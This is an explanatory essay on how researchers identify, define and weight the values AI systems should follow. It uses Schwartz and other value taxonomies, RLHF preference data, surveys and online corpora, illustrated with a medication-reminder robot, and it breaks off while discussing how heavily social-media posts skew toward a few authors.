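# Finding the values an AI system should follow: value taxonomies, online text, focus groups, surveys and preference elicitation

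## What a value label is and what it is used for

A value is something, such as privacy or fairness, that a person or group considers important and uses to judge actions. A value label is a named and defined value that someone has attached to a particular thing, such as a sentence in a forum post, a choice in a survey, a design requirement or a rule for an artificial intelligence (AI) system. People who build AI systems need these labels because nobody can train or test a model on the instruction "respect human values" until someone specifies which values are meant and what they require in the case at hand. Researchers have looked for answers in existing lists of values, text from the internet, focus groups, surveys, and tasks that make people trade one good thing off against another.

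### A missed dose

*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) describes a computer simulation of a robot that reminds an elderly resident to take medicine. The resident snoozes the reminder once and then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that the resident has still not taken the medicine. The robot can report this immediately to an off-site care worker, which allows a quick response but bypasses the resident. It can just record the missed dose in a log that the care worker reviews several times a week. Or it can remind the resident again, which only puts off the decision.

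No engineering fact settles how a care robot should respond when a resident misses a dose of medicine. Ramanayake and Nallur gave a simulated robot numerical settings for the resident's autonomy, the resident's wellbeing and the risk it would accept, and tested four combinations. When the medicine was a painkiller and the resident had missed no earlier doses, a robot set to favour autonomy and accept risk sent further reminders and then only logged the missed dose. One set to favour wellbeing alerted the care worker. A third, set to favour autonomy but accept hardly any risk, kept reminding the resident. With insulin, where a missed dose can kill, all four alerted the care worker immediately. Two ethicists scored each robot in light of its settings. In the painkiller case, they gave the logging robot 4 and 5 out of 5 and the alerting robot 4 and 3. The simulation was deliberately simple,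 with one scripted resident, but it does show that the settings make a difference when the stakes are low, which is also when reasonable people differ.

The designers had also made some decisions before any weighing began. They scored logging as good for autonomy because they assumed the resident meant to skip the dose. If the resident forgot, there was no choice to respect. They scored reporting to the care worker at −0.7, the same as disobeying the resident, on a scale where physical restraint is −1. Another designer could defend quite different numbers.

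A real product raises more questions of this sort. You and Zhou (2026), in *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support*, compared three systems: one that asks before it records a dose, one that records the dose and offers an undo button, and one that records it without doing either. Their 53 participants found the fully automatic version less interruptive but rated it lower on autonomy, trust, transparency and dignity. Designers also have to decide who sees the record. In the interviews for *Toward the Design of Sensing-Based Medication Adherence Aids*, 15 of 20 people who took medicine lived with someone they trusted, but only 4 of those 15 said that this person helped them keep to it. One man, asked whether his wife helped, answered "no, and I don't wear Velcro shoes either". A designer who sends missed-dose alerts to the spouse by default is making a choice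 about privacy and independence, perhaps without noticing.

### Values, preferences, norms and goals

Autonomy is a value, and the resident might appeal to it in decisions about medicine, money or the front door. A preference ranks one option above another, such as a reminder after breakfast above one before it, and may or may not reflect a value. Small preferences like this matter in practice. *Contexts and Mechanisms Related to the Efficacy of Digital Medication Adherence Interventions*, a review of digital tools for patients, recommends fitting the timing and frequency of reminders to the individual to prevent "alert fatigue". A norm is a rule of conduct that a group expects people to follow, such as knocking before entering a resident's room. A goal is a state of affairs someone wants to bring about, such as the resident taking today's blood-pressure tablet.

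*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 papers on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, and found that they often use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. It suggests treating values as the most general of the three. People form goals from their values in a particular setting, then rank the options by preference in light of both. Norms can represent the values of a group. Working back from a goal to a value is harder, because different values can lead to the same goal. A daughter may want her father to take the tablet because she cares about him or because she wants peace of mind for herself.

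Preferences have the same problem. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) points out that what people choose may differ from what they value because their circumstances constrain them or because they are giving up one value for another. A resident who lets the robot log everything may care a great deal about privacy but see no other way to keep living at home.

### Which values, what they mean and how they rank

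To label the values in the medicine reminder, someone has to find out which values matter, what each one means in that case, and how they rank when they conflict. A method can work well for one of these tasks and not help with the others.

Value identification means finding out which values matter in a setting. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) asked care-home residents, caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders about a robot that would remind residents of therapy appointments and walk them there. The researchers presented 14 values from the literature, each on a card with a definition. Participants picked each of the 14 at least once, and their remarks yielded eight more. Individuality, which was not on the original list, was the second most mentioned value, ahead of trust and safety.

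The name of a value on a card does not settle what people mean by it. The privacy card referred to a "legally protected, personal living environment", but participants talked about what the robot might say aloud in the hallway, whether it might come into the bedroom, and whether a resident could get away from it. One resident thought a knock was enough, while another wanted the robot to ask permission. People can even draw opposite conclusions from the same label, such as "good of the community". *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of a polluting factory that one person defends because jobs are good for the community and another opposes because pollution is bad for it.

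How values are ranked depends on the task as well as the person. In Zhong and Schmiedel's care home study, all the groups agreed that a resident may refuse therapy, which put autonomy before care, though everyone except the residents wanted the robot to try some persuasion first. When the question was whether a resident could walk back to the room alone, a caregiver put safety first. Liscio (2024), in *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence*, gives the example of mask mandates, where a person who usually puts freedom above safety may reverse the order in a pandemic.

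Liscio uses somewhat different steps to infer values: identifying the values relevant to a decision, classifying which of them a person's written reasons express, and estimating how that person ranks them. The classifying step produces the value labels. Liscio has no separate step for settling what each value means, and instead asks for context-specific values, which people define for one setting from the start. That seems right, since an annotator given only a value's name will supply their own definition.

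### The parts of a label and where labels enter a system

A full label has five parts. For the medicine reminder, one might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Name | Privacy |
| Definition | The resident decides who learns about a missed dose |
| Context | Reminders at home, for an adult who manages their own medicine |
| Item it is attached to | The rule for sharing the dose log with relatives |
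| Weight | Above the relatives' wish to know; below safety when a missed dose could kill |

Two people can agree on a value label and still disagree about the rule it stands for, so the label needs a definition. It also needs a weight, because without one it gives a designer no guidance when values conflict, which is when the designer most needs guidance.

People use value labels to train, design and test AI systems. In annotated training data, people mark texts with values from a list, and a model learns to predict the marks. Developers can also train a model using written principles. In Constitutional AI, a training method from the company Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own answers against a set of principles. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) notes that the model's final behaviour therefore depends on how good the principles are. Labels can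 also become design requirements. For example, You and Zhou would let a medicine system carry out routine, low-consequence actions by itself with clear feedback, but would make it ask for explicit confirmation before rare and serious ones. Testers also use labels to decide what to measure. You and Zhou, for instance, asked participants to rate autonomy and dignity.

The route that has had most influence on chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers of the kind that people preferred in comparisons. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets it out, developers first train the model on demonstrations. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From these picks the developers train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a score, and they finally adjust the first model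 so that its answers score higher. They ask for comparisons because, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), direct scores from people tend to be inconsistent. The usual formula, here as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives it, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

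Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the two answers, *r* is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If one answer scores 2 and the other 1, the model predicts that a person will prefer the first about 73% of the time. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, uses the same pairs without a separate reward model.

This procedure doesn't require a value label. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes the record of one comparison as a prompt, two answers, and a 1 or a 0 for which answer won. Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a skipped tablet and asks it to keep this from the family. One answer agrees, the other urges the user to tell someone, and the rater picks the first. The data contains the same 1 whether the rater was thinking of privacy, was thinking of autonomy, or liked the shorter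 answer.

### How rarely alignment research defines its values

An audit by Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, suggests that alignment researchers seldom fill this gap. The team started from four influential papers and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count, discarded those that mention value alignment only in passing, and kept 94, a number partly determined by how much they had time to read. Two co-authors read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, including whether it defines value, whether it treats values as preferences or as principles, and whose values it refers to.

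In 79% of the 94 papers Smart and colleagues reviewed, the researchers neither define nor describe what they mean by values. They use preferences to represent values in 82% of the papers and start from principles in 9%. In 91%, they name no particular group of people whose values the system should follow. Only 29 papers give the number of people who rated the answers, yet Smart and colleagues also report that 77% of the papers with human raters leave this number out. On a plain reading, these two figures cannot both be right, because if 29 papers were the remaining 23%, about 126 papers would have human raters, which is more than the whole sample.

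The annotations are less reliable than the reported agreement suggests. The team reports average agreement of around 85%, but the 15 rows of its agreement table average about 70%. Annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, but Cohen's kappa for that question is only 0.22. Kappa corrects for chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It is 0.47 for preferences versus principles and 0.06 for the size of the rater pool, which is surprisingly low for something a reader can look up. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the answers fall on one side. A version that allows for this gives 0.50, 0.71 and 0.28 for the three questions, in the same order. On both measures, the finding about preferences is the most reliable of these results and the size of the rater pool is the least reliable.

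The sample also leans toward work on preferences, because it consists of papers that cite the seed papers, and three of those four have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles. The 82% therefore describes that branch of the field. However, McKinlay and colleagues found the same blurring of terms in a separate literature search.

Some of the omission is deliberate. Smart and colleagues quote a 2018 paper by Jan Leike and co-authors, who present their approach as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" as long as people supply enough feedback. This approach has a practical advantage, since people find it easier to compare two answers than to state their values. But if raters decide what counts as good, readers need to know who the raters were. OpenAI was franker than most developers about InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, and wrote that it had aligned the model to the preferences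 of "mostly our labelers and researchers".

Researchers commonly separate normative alignment, which is deciding what values a system should follow, from technical alignment, which is getting the system to follow them. In their review, McKinlay and colleagues found much less research on the normative side, most of it at a high conceptual level. They describe alignment as beginning with "identification and operationalisation", in which people express their values and reconcile them with other people's, and developers interpret the result for the setting and turn it into something a system can act on. "Calibration" follows, with feedback and correction as people and circumstances change. Developers can end up back at the first stage, for example when a reminder already in use turns out to affect a relative whom nobody consulted.

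Value identification comes first in the process, and it leaves open what a system should do with the values people report. McKinlay and colleagues describe calibration as the neglected stage. Most of the studies they found with human participants dealt with identification, by modelling what users value or prefer. But most of the papers took their notion of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, and none set out to improve how people express values, goals or preferences. The gap may be narrower than it looks, because the search covered only computer science papers up to November 2023 and a single person did the coding. The reviewers refer readers to value-sensitive design, an older tradition in which a core part of designing a technology is finding out what the people it affects care about.

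## Choosing a list of values to start from

Most projects start from a list of values that somebody drew up for another purpose. The 14 value cards in Zhong and Schmiedel's care-home study, for example, came from earlier literature. A value taxonomy is an organised list of values with definitions, meant for use in many studies or systems. Psychologists created the best-known ones to explain human behaviour, and their reasons for keeping or dropping a value had nothing to do with AI. The most widely used list has no separate value for health, an obvious candidate for a robot that reminds people to take their medicine, because health's position among the other values varied too much between survey samples.

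### Rokeach's 36 values

The social psychologist Milton Rokeach published his value survey in 1973. He defined a value as an enduring belief that some way of behaving, or some end state of life, is preferable to its opposite. His survey lists 18 "terminal" values, which are states a person might want to reach, such as freedom, family security and salvation, and 18 "instrumental" values, which are ways of behaving, such as being honest, polite or obedient. Respondents ranked each set by importance as guiding principles in their lives.

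Ranking forces people to choose between values instead of calling them all important, which is useful for anyone who needs weights. But respondents can't record a tie or indicate that the bottom half of the list means nothing to them. And because they rank the two sets separately, the rankings don't show whether they would put honesty above freedom.

Rokeach collected several hundred values from about 130 people and a literature review, then cut them down to 36. Keith Gibbins and Iain Walker objected in 1993 that he lacked adequate criteria for the cuts, and that two people who rank the same word may mean different things by it. The list includes neither privacy nor health. A team using the list to label the medicine reminder could record the resident's wish to be independent, but would have no label for who sees the dose log.

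### Schwartz's circle

Shalom Schwartz wanted a set of values that people in every society would recognise, so he derived them from three requirements of human survival: the needs of the body, coordination between people, and the welfare of groups (Schwartz, 2021, *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*). His 1992 theory had ten values. A 2012 revision divided several of them and added face and humility.

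| Broad group | Ten values | Nineteen values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Freedom of thought; freedom of action |
| | Stimulation | Unchanged |
| Between openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Unchanged |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Unchanged |
| | Power | Power over people; power over resources |
| Between self-enhancement and conservation | | Face (protecting one's public image) |
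| Conservation | Security | Personal; societal |
| | Tradition | Unchanged in name, but without humility |
| | Conformity | Obeying rules; not upsetting others |
| Between conservation and self-transcendence | | Humility |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Caring for one's own group; being dependable |
| | Universalism | Concern for all people; nature; tolerance |

Requiring values to be universal can exclude ones that matter to particular communities. Schwartz considered spirituality as an eleventh value but dropped it because it didn't play a major role in all cultures. A designer working for a religious community might think that a poor reason to leave it out.

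Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, so one action can serve both, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. For instance, defying authority serves self-direction and stimulation but goes against conformity. This is the most useful part of the theory for a designer because it helps them anticipate where disagreements will arise.

The evidence for the circle comes largely from multidimensional scaling. Researchers measure how strongly people's answers to each pair of questions correlate, then have a computer map the questions so that strongly correlated ones lie close together. If the theory is right, the questions for each value should occupy one region, and the regions should follow the predicted order around the circle. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) looked for finer divisions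 in the maps of 344 samples from 83 countries. They then wrote a new questionnaire with three questions for each of 19 values and gave it to 6,059 people in 10 countries. The answers supported separating the 19 values and mostly supported the predicted order.

Some results did not fit Schwartz's theory. Universalism and benevolence swapped places in about half of the older samples that had used one of his two questionnaires. Humility separated from tradition in only about 40% of the samples that had used the other questionnaire. The health item, which the theory had placed under security, landed far from security in 45% of 255 samples. Schwartz and colleagues took this as a sign that health is a separate value whose meaning may vary considerably between cultures, but they did not add it to the theory.

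Schwartz has always described the circle of values as a continuum, like the colours, that researchers can divide as suits them, so neither ten nor 19 is the true number. Finer divisions can still reveal differences that a single value, such as "security", would hide. In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany, people who cared about societal security were more likely to expect bad consequences from immigration, while concern for personal security did not predict these expectations.

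### Abstract terms and portraits

Schwartz developed two kinds of questionnaire. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 57 abstract terms, such as "equality" or "wealth", each with a short explanation. They first pick the most and least important terms, then rate the rest against those on a scale from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, people read short descriptions of someone, such as "It is important to her never to annoy anyone", and rate how much that person resembles them. The original has 40 items. The European Social Survey has used a 21-item version since 2002, and the version for all 19 values has 57 items.

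The abstract survey works only if people have put their values into words and can report them, while the portraits only require people to recognise someone like themselves, which seems a safer assumption. Schwartz reports that the maps separated all ten values in 30% of samples for the abstract survey, 44% for the 40-item portraits, 79% for the 21-item version and 80% for the newest. Schwartz points out that the 21-item figure makes that version look better than it should, because its samples all had more than 1,000 people and came from relatively developed countries. Most of the other samples had 150 to 300 people.

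### Correcting for how people use the scale

Some people give high ratings to everything and others give low ones. Suppose two care-home residents rate four portraits from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"):

| Value | Resident A | Resident B | A, minus own mean | B, minus own mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 6 | 4 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Security | 5 | 3 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
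| Tradition | 4 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Power | 3 | 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Mean | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the raw ratings, A scores higher than B on everything. A's rating for tradition even equals B's rating for self-direction, which is what B cares about most. Someone comparing the two would conclude that A values independence more. Schwartz's correction, known as centring, subtracts each person's mean:

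$$c_{pv} = x_{pv} - \bar{x}_p$$

Here *x*ₚᵥ is person *p*'s score for value *v*, and *x̄*ₚ is the mean of all that person's ratings. The two residents now have identical scores, which is correct if only their order of priorities matters. GESIS, a German social science institute that documents the 21-item scale, recommends centred scores for comparing the priorities of people or groups, and raw scores for studying how the values relate to one another or for using several values together to predict something else.

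Centring assumes that A's higher ratings are just a habit. If A does care more about all four values, centring deletes that difference. A resident who rates every portrait 6 and one who rates every portrait 1 both end up with a row of zeros. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that a high average can mean that values in general guide a person more, and that this should show up in things like a sense of direction in life. In their five main samples, the dimension that captured the most variation in people's answers (27% to 46%) correlated between 0.978 and 0.995 with the mean rating, so centring removes the largest pattern in the data.

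Centring can also change a result a lot. Borg and Bardi cite a review of 60 studies in which power correlated −0.57 with agreeableness, a personality trait, when researchers had centred the ratings and −0.25 when they had not. A designer who needs to know which value should take priority in a conflict should use the centred scores but keep the raw ones. If relatives rate everything low, they may not mind much how the robot behaves, and centring would hide that.

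### Comparing countries

Centring doesn't help if people in two countries understand the questions differently. Researchers check for this in stages, using tests of measurement invariance. They first test whether the same items group together in each country. They then test whether each item is tied equally strongly to its value. If so, they can compare correlations across countries, such as the one between valuing security and opposing immigration. The strictest test is whether people who hold a value equally strongly give the same ratings wherever they live. Unless a questionnaire passes this test, its average ratings can't show that one country values tradition more than another.

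In 2008, Eldad Davidov, Peter Schmidt and Schwartz applied these tests to the 21-item scale, using data from 20 countries. The scale passed the first two tests but passed the strictest only within some subsets of the countries.

GESIS fitted the ten-value model to answers collected in 2012 from 54,673 people in 29 countries. One common measure of fit was 0.892, where 1 is perfect and researchers often look for at least 0.90. GESIS considers the fit good, but its model lets the link between each item and its value differ by country, so the result is evidence only about whether the same items belong together. In the German data, the estimated correlation was 0.98 between power and achievement and 0.92 between conformity and tradition, so German respondents hardly distinguished the values in either pair.

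The scale also has few items per value, and items for the same value can be quite different. One of the two tradition items describes a person who is humble and modest, the other someone who follows religious or family customs. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the items for a value, is only 0.40 for tradition across all the countries, against 0.72 for achievement, according to GESIS. GESIS explains that the survey's designers chose items to cover the breadth of each value, and says the scores still predict attitudes well. That is a fair defence for research on large populations, but less reassuring for someone who wants to infer what one user cares about.

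The 57-item version does better. Schwartz and Cieciuch, in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested it on 53,472 people in 32 languages. It measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups, two more reliably in most groups, and the remaining two less reliably.

A company can therefore use these questionnaires to study how people's priorities relate to their attitudes in different countries. But it would have weak grounds for making its chatbot give more weight to tradition in one country because average ratings were higher there. Countries may also differ less than the company expects. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) draws on findings from 82 countries and reports that individuals differ widely in their priorities, but that the average ranking of values is similar in most societies.

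### Lists for morality and for technology

Moral Foundations Theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists, covers a narrower range of values than Schwartz's theory. It tries to explain moral intuitions, the quick sense that something is wrong, and why people with different politics condemn different things. Its foundations are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. Pleasure and success are missing because people can want them without thinking anyone is morally obliged to provide them. *ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) criticizes lists based on the theory for also leaving out honesty and creativity. The lack of honesty is a serious gap for anyone labelling a chatbot's answers. But the theory was never meant to list everything people care about, and having only six categories may help annotators who have to label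 thousands of moral arguments.

McKinlay and colleagues refer their readers to value sensitive design, a tradition whose list of values began with technology. Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and Alan Borning named 13 values that often come up when people design computer systems: human welfare, ownership and property, privacy, freedom from bias, universal usability, trust, autonomy, informed consent, accountability, courtesy, identity, calmness and environmental sustainability. The medicine reminder needs informed consent and accountability, which the psychologists' lists lack. But this list leaves out tradition, achievement and pleasure, and there is no body of survey data on how its values relate to one another. Friedman, Kahn and Borning warn that it is incomplete and that some of its values overlap. They offer it as a set of prompts for designers, who are then supposed to ask the people affected.

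Philosophers have tried to justify a list by argument. *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023) proposes five values grounded in human survival, arguing that ethics requires people to exist. The five can be read narrowly as the minimum for humanity to continue, or more generously as the basis for individuals and societies to flourish. Han, Kelly and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning artificial intelligence with human values*, start from phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience. They conclude that people can define a finite set of values and adapt it to the stable life tasks that AI systems will take on.

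An argument of this kind gives a reason for each value, which a survey can't do, but it helps a designer little with specific decisions. Nobody can work out from the survival of humanity whether a robot should report a missed painkiller. Researchers also disagree about whether a finite set of values is possible. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, argue that new values keep emerging with new technologies and uses, and they describe firefighters in Costa Rica whose values were "categorically different" from those of firefighters in Catalonia. Han and colleagues would presumably answer that the tasks are stable even if the technology isn't, which is plausible for taking medicine but less so for tasks like confiding in a chatbot.

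### ValueCompass and the conduct of a machine

ValueCompass tries to turn Schwartz's list into one for AI. For the first version, described in *A Framework of Fundamental Values for Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) took 58 values from Schwartz's work and looked for gaps. They collected 518 papers on human-AI alignment, had the language model GPT-4o summarise the values in each, and checked the summaries by hand. After discarding whatever matched a Schwartz value, they had 11 additions, including truthfulness, interpretability, customisation and autonomy. They then merged similar items to reduce the work for respondents, which left 49 statements about what "AI should" do. The additions do not include informed consent, and because they come from papers by AI researchers, a value those researchers neglect would still be missing.

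Seventy-two people each rated the statements for AI in two of four settings: writing, education, public services and health care. The most common answer was some form of agreement for 35 of the 49 statements and disagreement for five. Four of those five said that AI should make independent decisions, take risks or seek adventure, operate without human control, and be in charge. The fifth was labelled "a world at peace", but the statement people rated was that AI should "participate in democracy and embrace diversity", so they may well have objected to a machine taking part in politics rather than to peace.

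Autonomy is an even clearer example of the difficulty. Most people want more of it for the resident in the medicine reminder example, but people reject it in ValueCompass, where it means the machine's autonomy. Around 30% of respondents also thought that wealth, spiritual life and religious devotion were irrelevant to AI. One said that a system for doctors should "not indulge in life's pleasures".

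In the 2025 version, the team dropped the additions and went back to 56 Schwartz values, which 112 people in seven countries rated. People again dismissed ambition, wealth and enjoying life as irrelevant. Part of the problem is grammatical, because Schwartz's values describe what a person wants from life and don't make sense with "AI" as the subject of the sentence. Shen and colleagues didn't ask whether AI should help people enjoy life, so their results can't show that pleasure has no place in a list for AI.

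### What a standard list gives, and what it costs

The 2025 study also supports using a list together with open questions. When Shen and colleagues let people describe their priorities in their own words, 27 mentioned fairness, 19 trustworthiness, 10 accuracy and 8 transparency. Accuracy and transparency are not on Schwartz's list. But people also overlook things that matter to them until they see them named. They frequently endorsed national security when they saw it on the list, but it is not among the priorities that the team reports from the open answers.

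Many people have also already tried out the definitions in a standard list. For each translation of his questionnaires, Schwartz has one person translate the English and another, who hasn't seen the original, translate it back. He comments on about half the items, and the process typically takes three rounds. A project team writing its own list over two weeks will not check its wording as carefully. Two teams that use the same list can also compare their results, which is nearly impossible when one has measured "dignity" and the other "respect".

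Critics usually complain that the terms in Schwartz's list are too abstract to settle anything. Schwartz replies that he made them abstract on purpose, because he wanted values that hold across situations. He accepts that a person's priorities in one situation may differ from their general ones, and notes that researchers can measure values at work or in the family by changing the instructions. This can show how people rank the values in that setting, but not what they mean by them. For example, telling people to think about their care home doesn't reveal that, for them, privacy is about what the robot says in the hallway. Other researchers have tested Schwartz's list against lists made for a single context.

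The list may also be limited by the cultures its makers sampled. The 10 countries in the 2012 study were Finland, Germany, Israel, Italy, New Zealand, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States, and nearly two thirds of the participants were students. Schwartz and colleagues argue that convenience samples are enough because they were testing how values are structured, not comparing how much people in each country care about them. Later work covered 49 cultural groups. A more serious objection is that careful translation can show that people in many places understand the 19 values, but not that they have no others.

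### From an abstract value to a checkable condition

Even a well-defined list doesn't tell a programmer what to test. Osman and d'Inverno propose writing a taxonomy as a graph, with abstract values at the top and conditions that a computer can check at the bottom. Formally, a taxonomy is a triple:

$$V = (N, E, I)$$

*N* is a set of nodes, *E* is a set of arrows that run from more general nodes to more specific ones, and *I* gives a node its importance, if anyone has specified it. Some nodes are labels, such as "fairness". Others are properties, which are statements that a machine can evaluate as true or false, and these have no nodes below them. The arrows never form a loop, but a node may have two parents, so this is a graph and not a tree. "Equal treatment", for example, is a more specific form of both "equality" and "social justice".

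Osman and d'Inverno's main example is an app through which neighbours help one another. The community understands fairness as balanced give and take, and the condition to check is that nobody asks for more help than they offer. Another community then adopts the app to support older people, who mostly need help and don't volunteer. Under the old condition, they would count as unfair. This community keeps "fairness" at the top but gives it a different branch, which leads to an even division of work among the volunteers. For the medicine reminder, a branch could run from "privacy" to "the resident decides who learns about a missed dose", and from there to "the system sent no missed-dose message to anyone the resident had not approved". A tester can check this last condition in the message log.

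A machine needs only the conditions at the bottom, but without the rest, the second community could not tell what the rule about asking for help was for, and so could not replace it with a better one. Osman and d'Inverno argue that checkable conditions don't commit a designer to judging actions by their results, because a condition can apply to the action itself, as a ban on lying does.

Importance has to be consistent from top to bottom. In the model, a parent's importance combines the importance of its children by a rule *A* with three properties. The order of the children makes no difference. If all the children have the same importance, the parent has it too. And raising one child's importance never lowers the parent's. The last two guarantee that the parent falls between its least and most important child. If *m* is the lowest and *M* the highest of the children's weights λ₁ to λₙ, then

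$$m = A(m,\dots,m) \le A(\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n) \le A(M,\dots,M) = M$$

Osman and d'Inverno set a value's importance to the simple average of its children's, on a scale from −1 (opposition) to 1. This lets users calculate a missing weight. For example, if fairness has importance 0.6 and one of its two children has 0.8, the other must have 0.4. The same rule can show that weights are inconsistent. If fairness has 0.9 and one of the two children has 0.2, the other would need 1.6, which is off the scale, so at least one of the given weights must be revised.

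A drawback of averaging is that adding a minor condition can lower a value's weight. Suppose safety has two conditions, weighted 0.9 and 0.7, so its own weight is 0.8. If a designer adds a third condition with a weight of 0.2, safety drops to 0.6, although nobody cares about it any less. Using the highest weight among the children would avoid this and still satisfy all three requirements. Osman and d'Inverno leave the exact rule open, but the highest weight looks like the better choice for values where a single failure can kill someone.

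The graph can only record what somebody has decided. Osman and d'Inverno are applying their model with doctors at the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, using the four standard values of medical ethics. The three doctors in the discussion ranked justice first, followed by avoiding harm, autonomy and doing good, but patients might well have ranked autonomy higher.

### Choosing and adapting a list

What a team wants to do with its labels should decide where it starts.

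| Purpose | Reasonable starting list | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the priorities of different populations | Schwartz's 19 values, with the 57-item portraits | Whether average scores are comparable between the groups |
| Label moral arguments in text | Moral foundations | Honesty and non-moral values |
| Design a product | The value sensitive design list | Pleasure, tradition and local values |
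| Survey opinion on how AI should behave | ValueCompass (2024) | Whether each statement is about the person or the machine |

There may also be a list made for the setting in question. *Co-creating Humanistic AI AgeTech to Support Dynamic Care Ecosystems* defines six values for AI in technology for older people in everyday language, and arranges them in a circle by how closely they are related. A team building the medicine robot would do better to start with these six than with 57 abstract terms. A team auditing the preference data used to train chatbots can use Value Imprint, a taxonomy built for that purpose.

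The level of detail can vary within one list. Schwartz and colleagues explicitly allow researchers to use the narrow values in the part of the circle that interests them and to merge neighbouring values elsewhere. For the reminder, freedom of action and personal security should each have their own label, while power and achievement can probably share one, especially since German respondents barely distinguished them. Merging values from opposite sides of the circle would hide the conflict between them, which the labels should show.

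Almost any list will need additions. A team that wants to compare its results with earlier surveys should keep the standard items unchanged and put its own in a separate block, because the old scores are not a safe benchmark for a reworded item. Respondents also need a way to mark a value as irrelevant and a space to name one that is missing. In Zhong and Schmiedel's study, individuality came up only because people could discuss values that weren't on the cards.

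For each value kept on the list, the team should write down whose value it is and at least one condition that would violate it. "Autonomy" meets this requirement if it is written as "the resident can refuse a reminder, and the system then stops until the next dose", because another reminder before that dose would be a violation. If two team members write conditions that contradict each other, they learn with little effort that they meant different things by the value.

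## Choosing online text, and whose values it records

A team that starts from a standard list may find out late which values the list left out. It can catch some of them earlier by reading what people have already written. Value mining means extracting values from an existing body of text, called a corpus.

Choosing a corpus is a sampling decision, like choosing whom to invite to a survey, because the people who wrote the text will represent everyone who didn't. Suppose the team building the medicine reminder collects posts from a forum for family carers. The posts will be mostly by sons and daughters, and many will be about worry, guilt and safety. The parents who take the tablets will appear only as their carers describe them.

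### What online text offers

Forum users write without a researcher's questions to answer, so they bring up whatever bothers them, including values that a researcher's list would have missed. They also describe incidents in their own words, which helps a team work out what a value such as privacy means in a particular setting.

Online text is also plentiful and cheap. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collected 626,714 moral judgments about 32,766 real-life stories from six months of a single forum, while the 2025 ValueCompass survey had 112 respondents. But researchers can't ask follow-up questions, or tell whether people who never mention privacy don't care about it or take it for granted.

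| Corpus | Who writes | About what | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forums | People with a problem or a strong interest, often under a pseudonym | Conflicts, illness, hobbies | Strangers who share the interest |
| Social media | Mostly a small group of frequent posters | News, politics, daily life | Followers, and anyone the ranking software shows the post to |
| Product reviews | Buyers, especially delighted or angry ones | Price, reliability, ease of use | Other buyers and the seller |
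| Comments to public consultations | Affected people, organisations, campaigns | One proposed rule | Officials |
| Chatbot conversations | Users of that chatbot | Tasks and questions | The chatbot, usually in private |

Product reviews underrepresent people with moderate opinions. Nan Hu, Paul Pavlou and Jie Zhang showed in 2009 that online ratings tend to form a J shape, with many five-star ratings, some one-star ratings and few in between. Reviews also leave out everyone who decided against buying the product. The reviewer of a care robot may well be the daughter who paid for it rather than the parent it cares for.

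People who respond to a public consultation usually give reasons, which makes their comments good material for labeling values. But the number of comments is a poor measure of support. In 2021, New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 US proposal about internet regulation were fake. One college student submitted 7.7 million of the fake comments.

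Chatbot conversations are mostly requests for help, so values tend to appear indirectly, for example when someone asks for a less rude version of an email. The best-known public collections are also shaped by self-selection. WildChat, released in 2024, contains a million conversations with people who agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT, and who probably asked their more private questions elsewhere.

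### A few people write most of it

In 2019, the Pew Research Center found that the most active 10% of adult US Twitter users wrote 80% of the tweets by US adults. The median user posted twice a month. A random sample of those tweets would therefore include, on average, 36 times as many tweets from each user in the top 10% as from each of the other users. A team can avoid this by sampling authors instead of posts, or by capping the number of posts it takes from each author.

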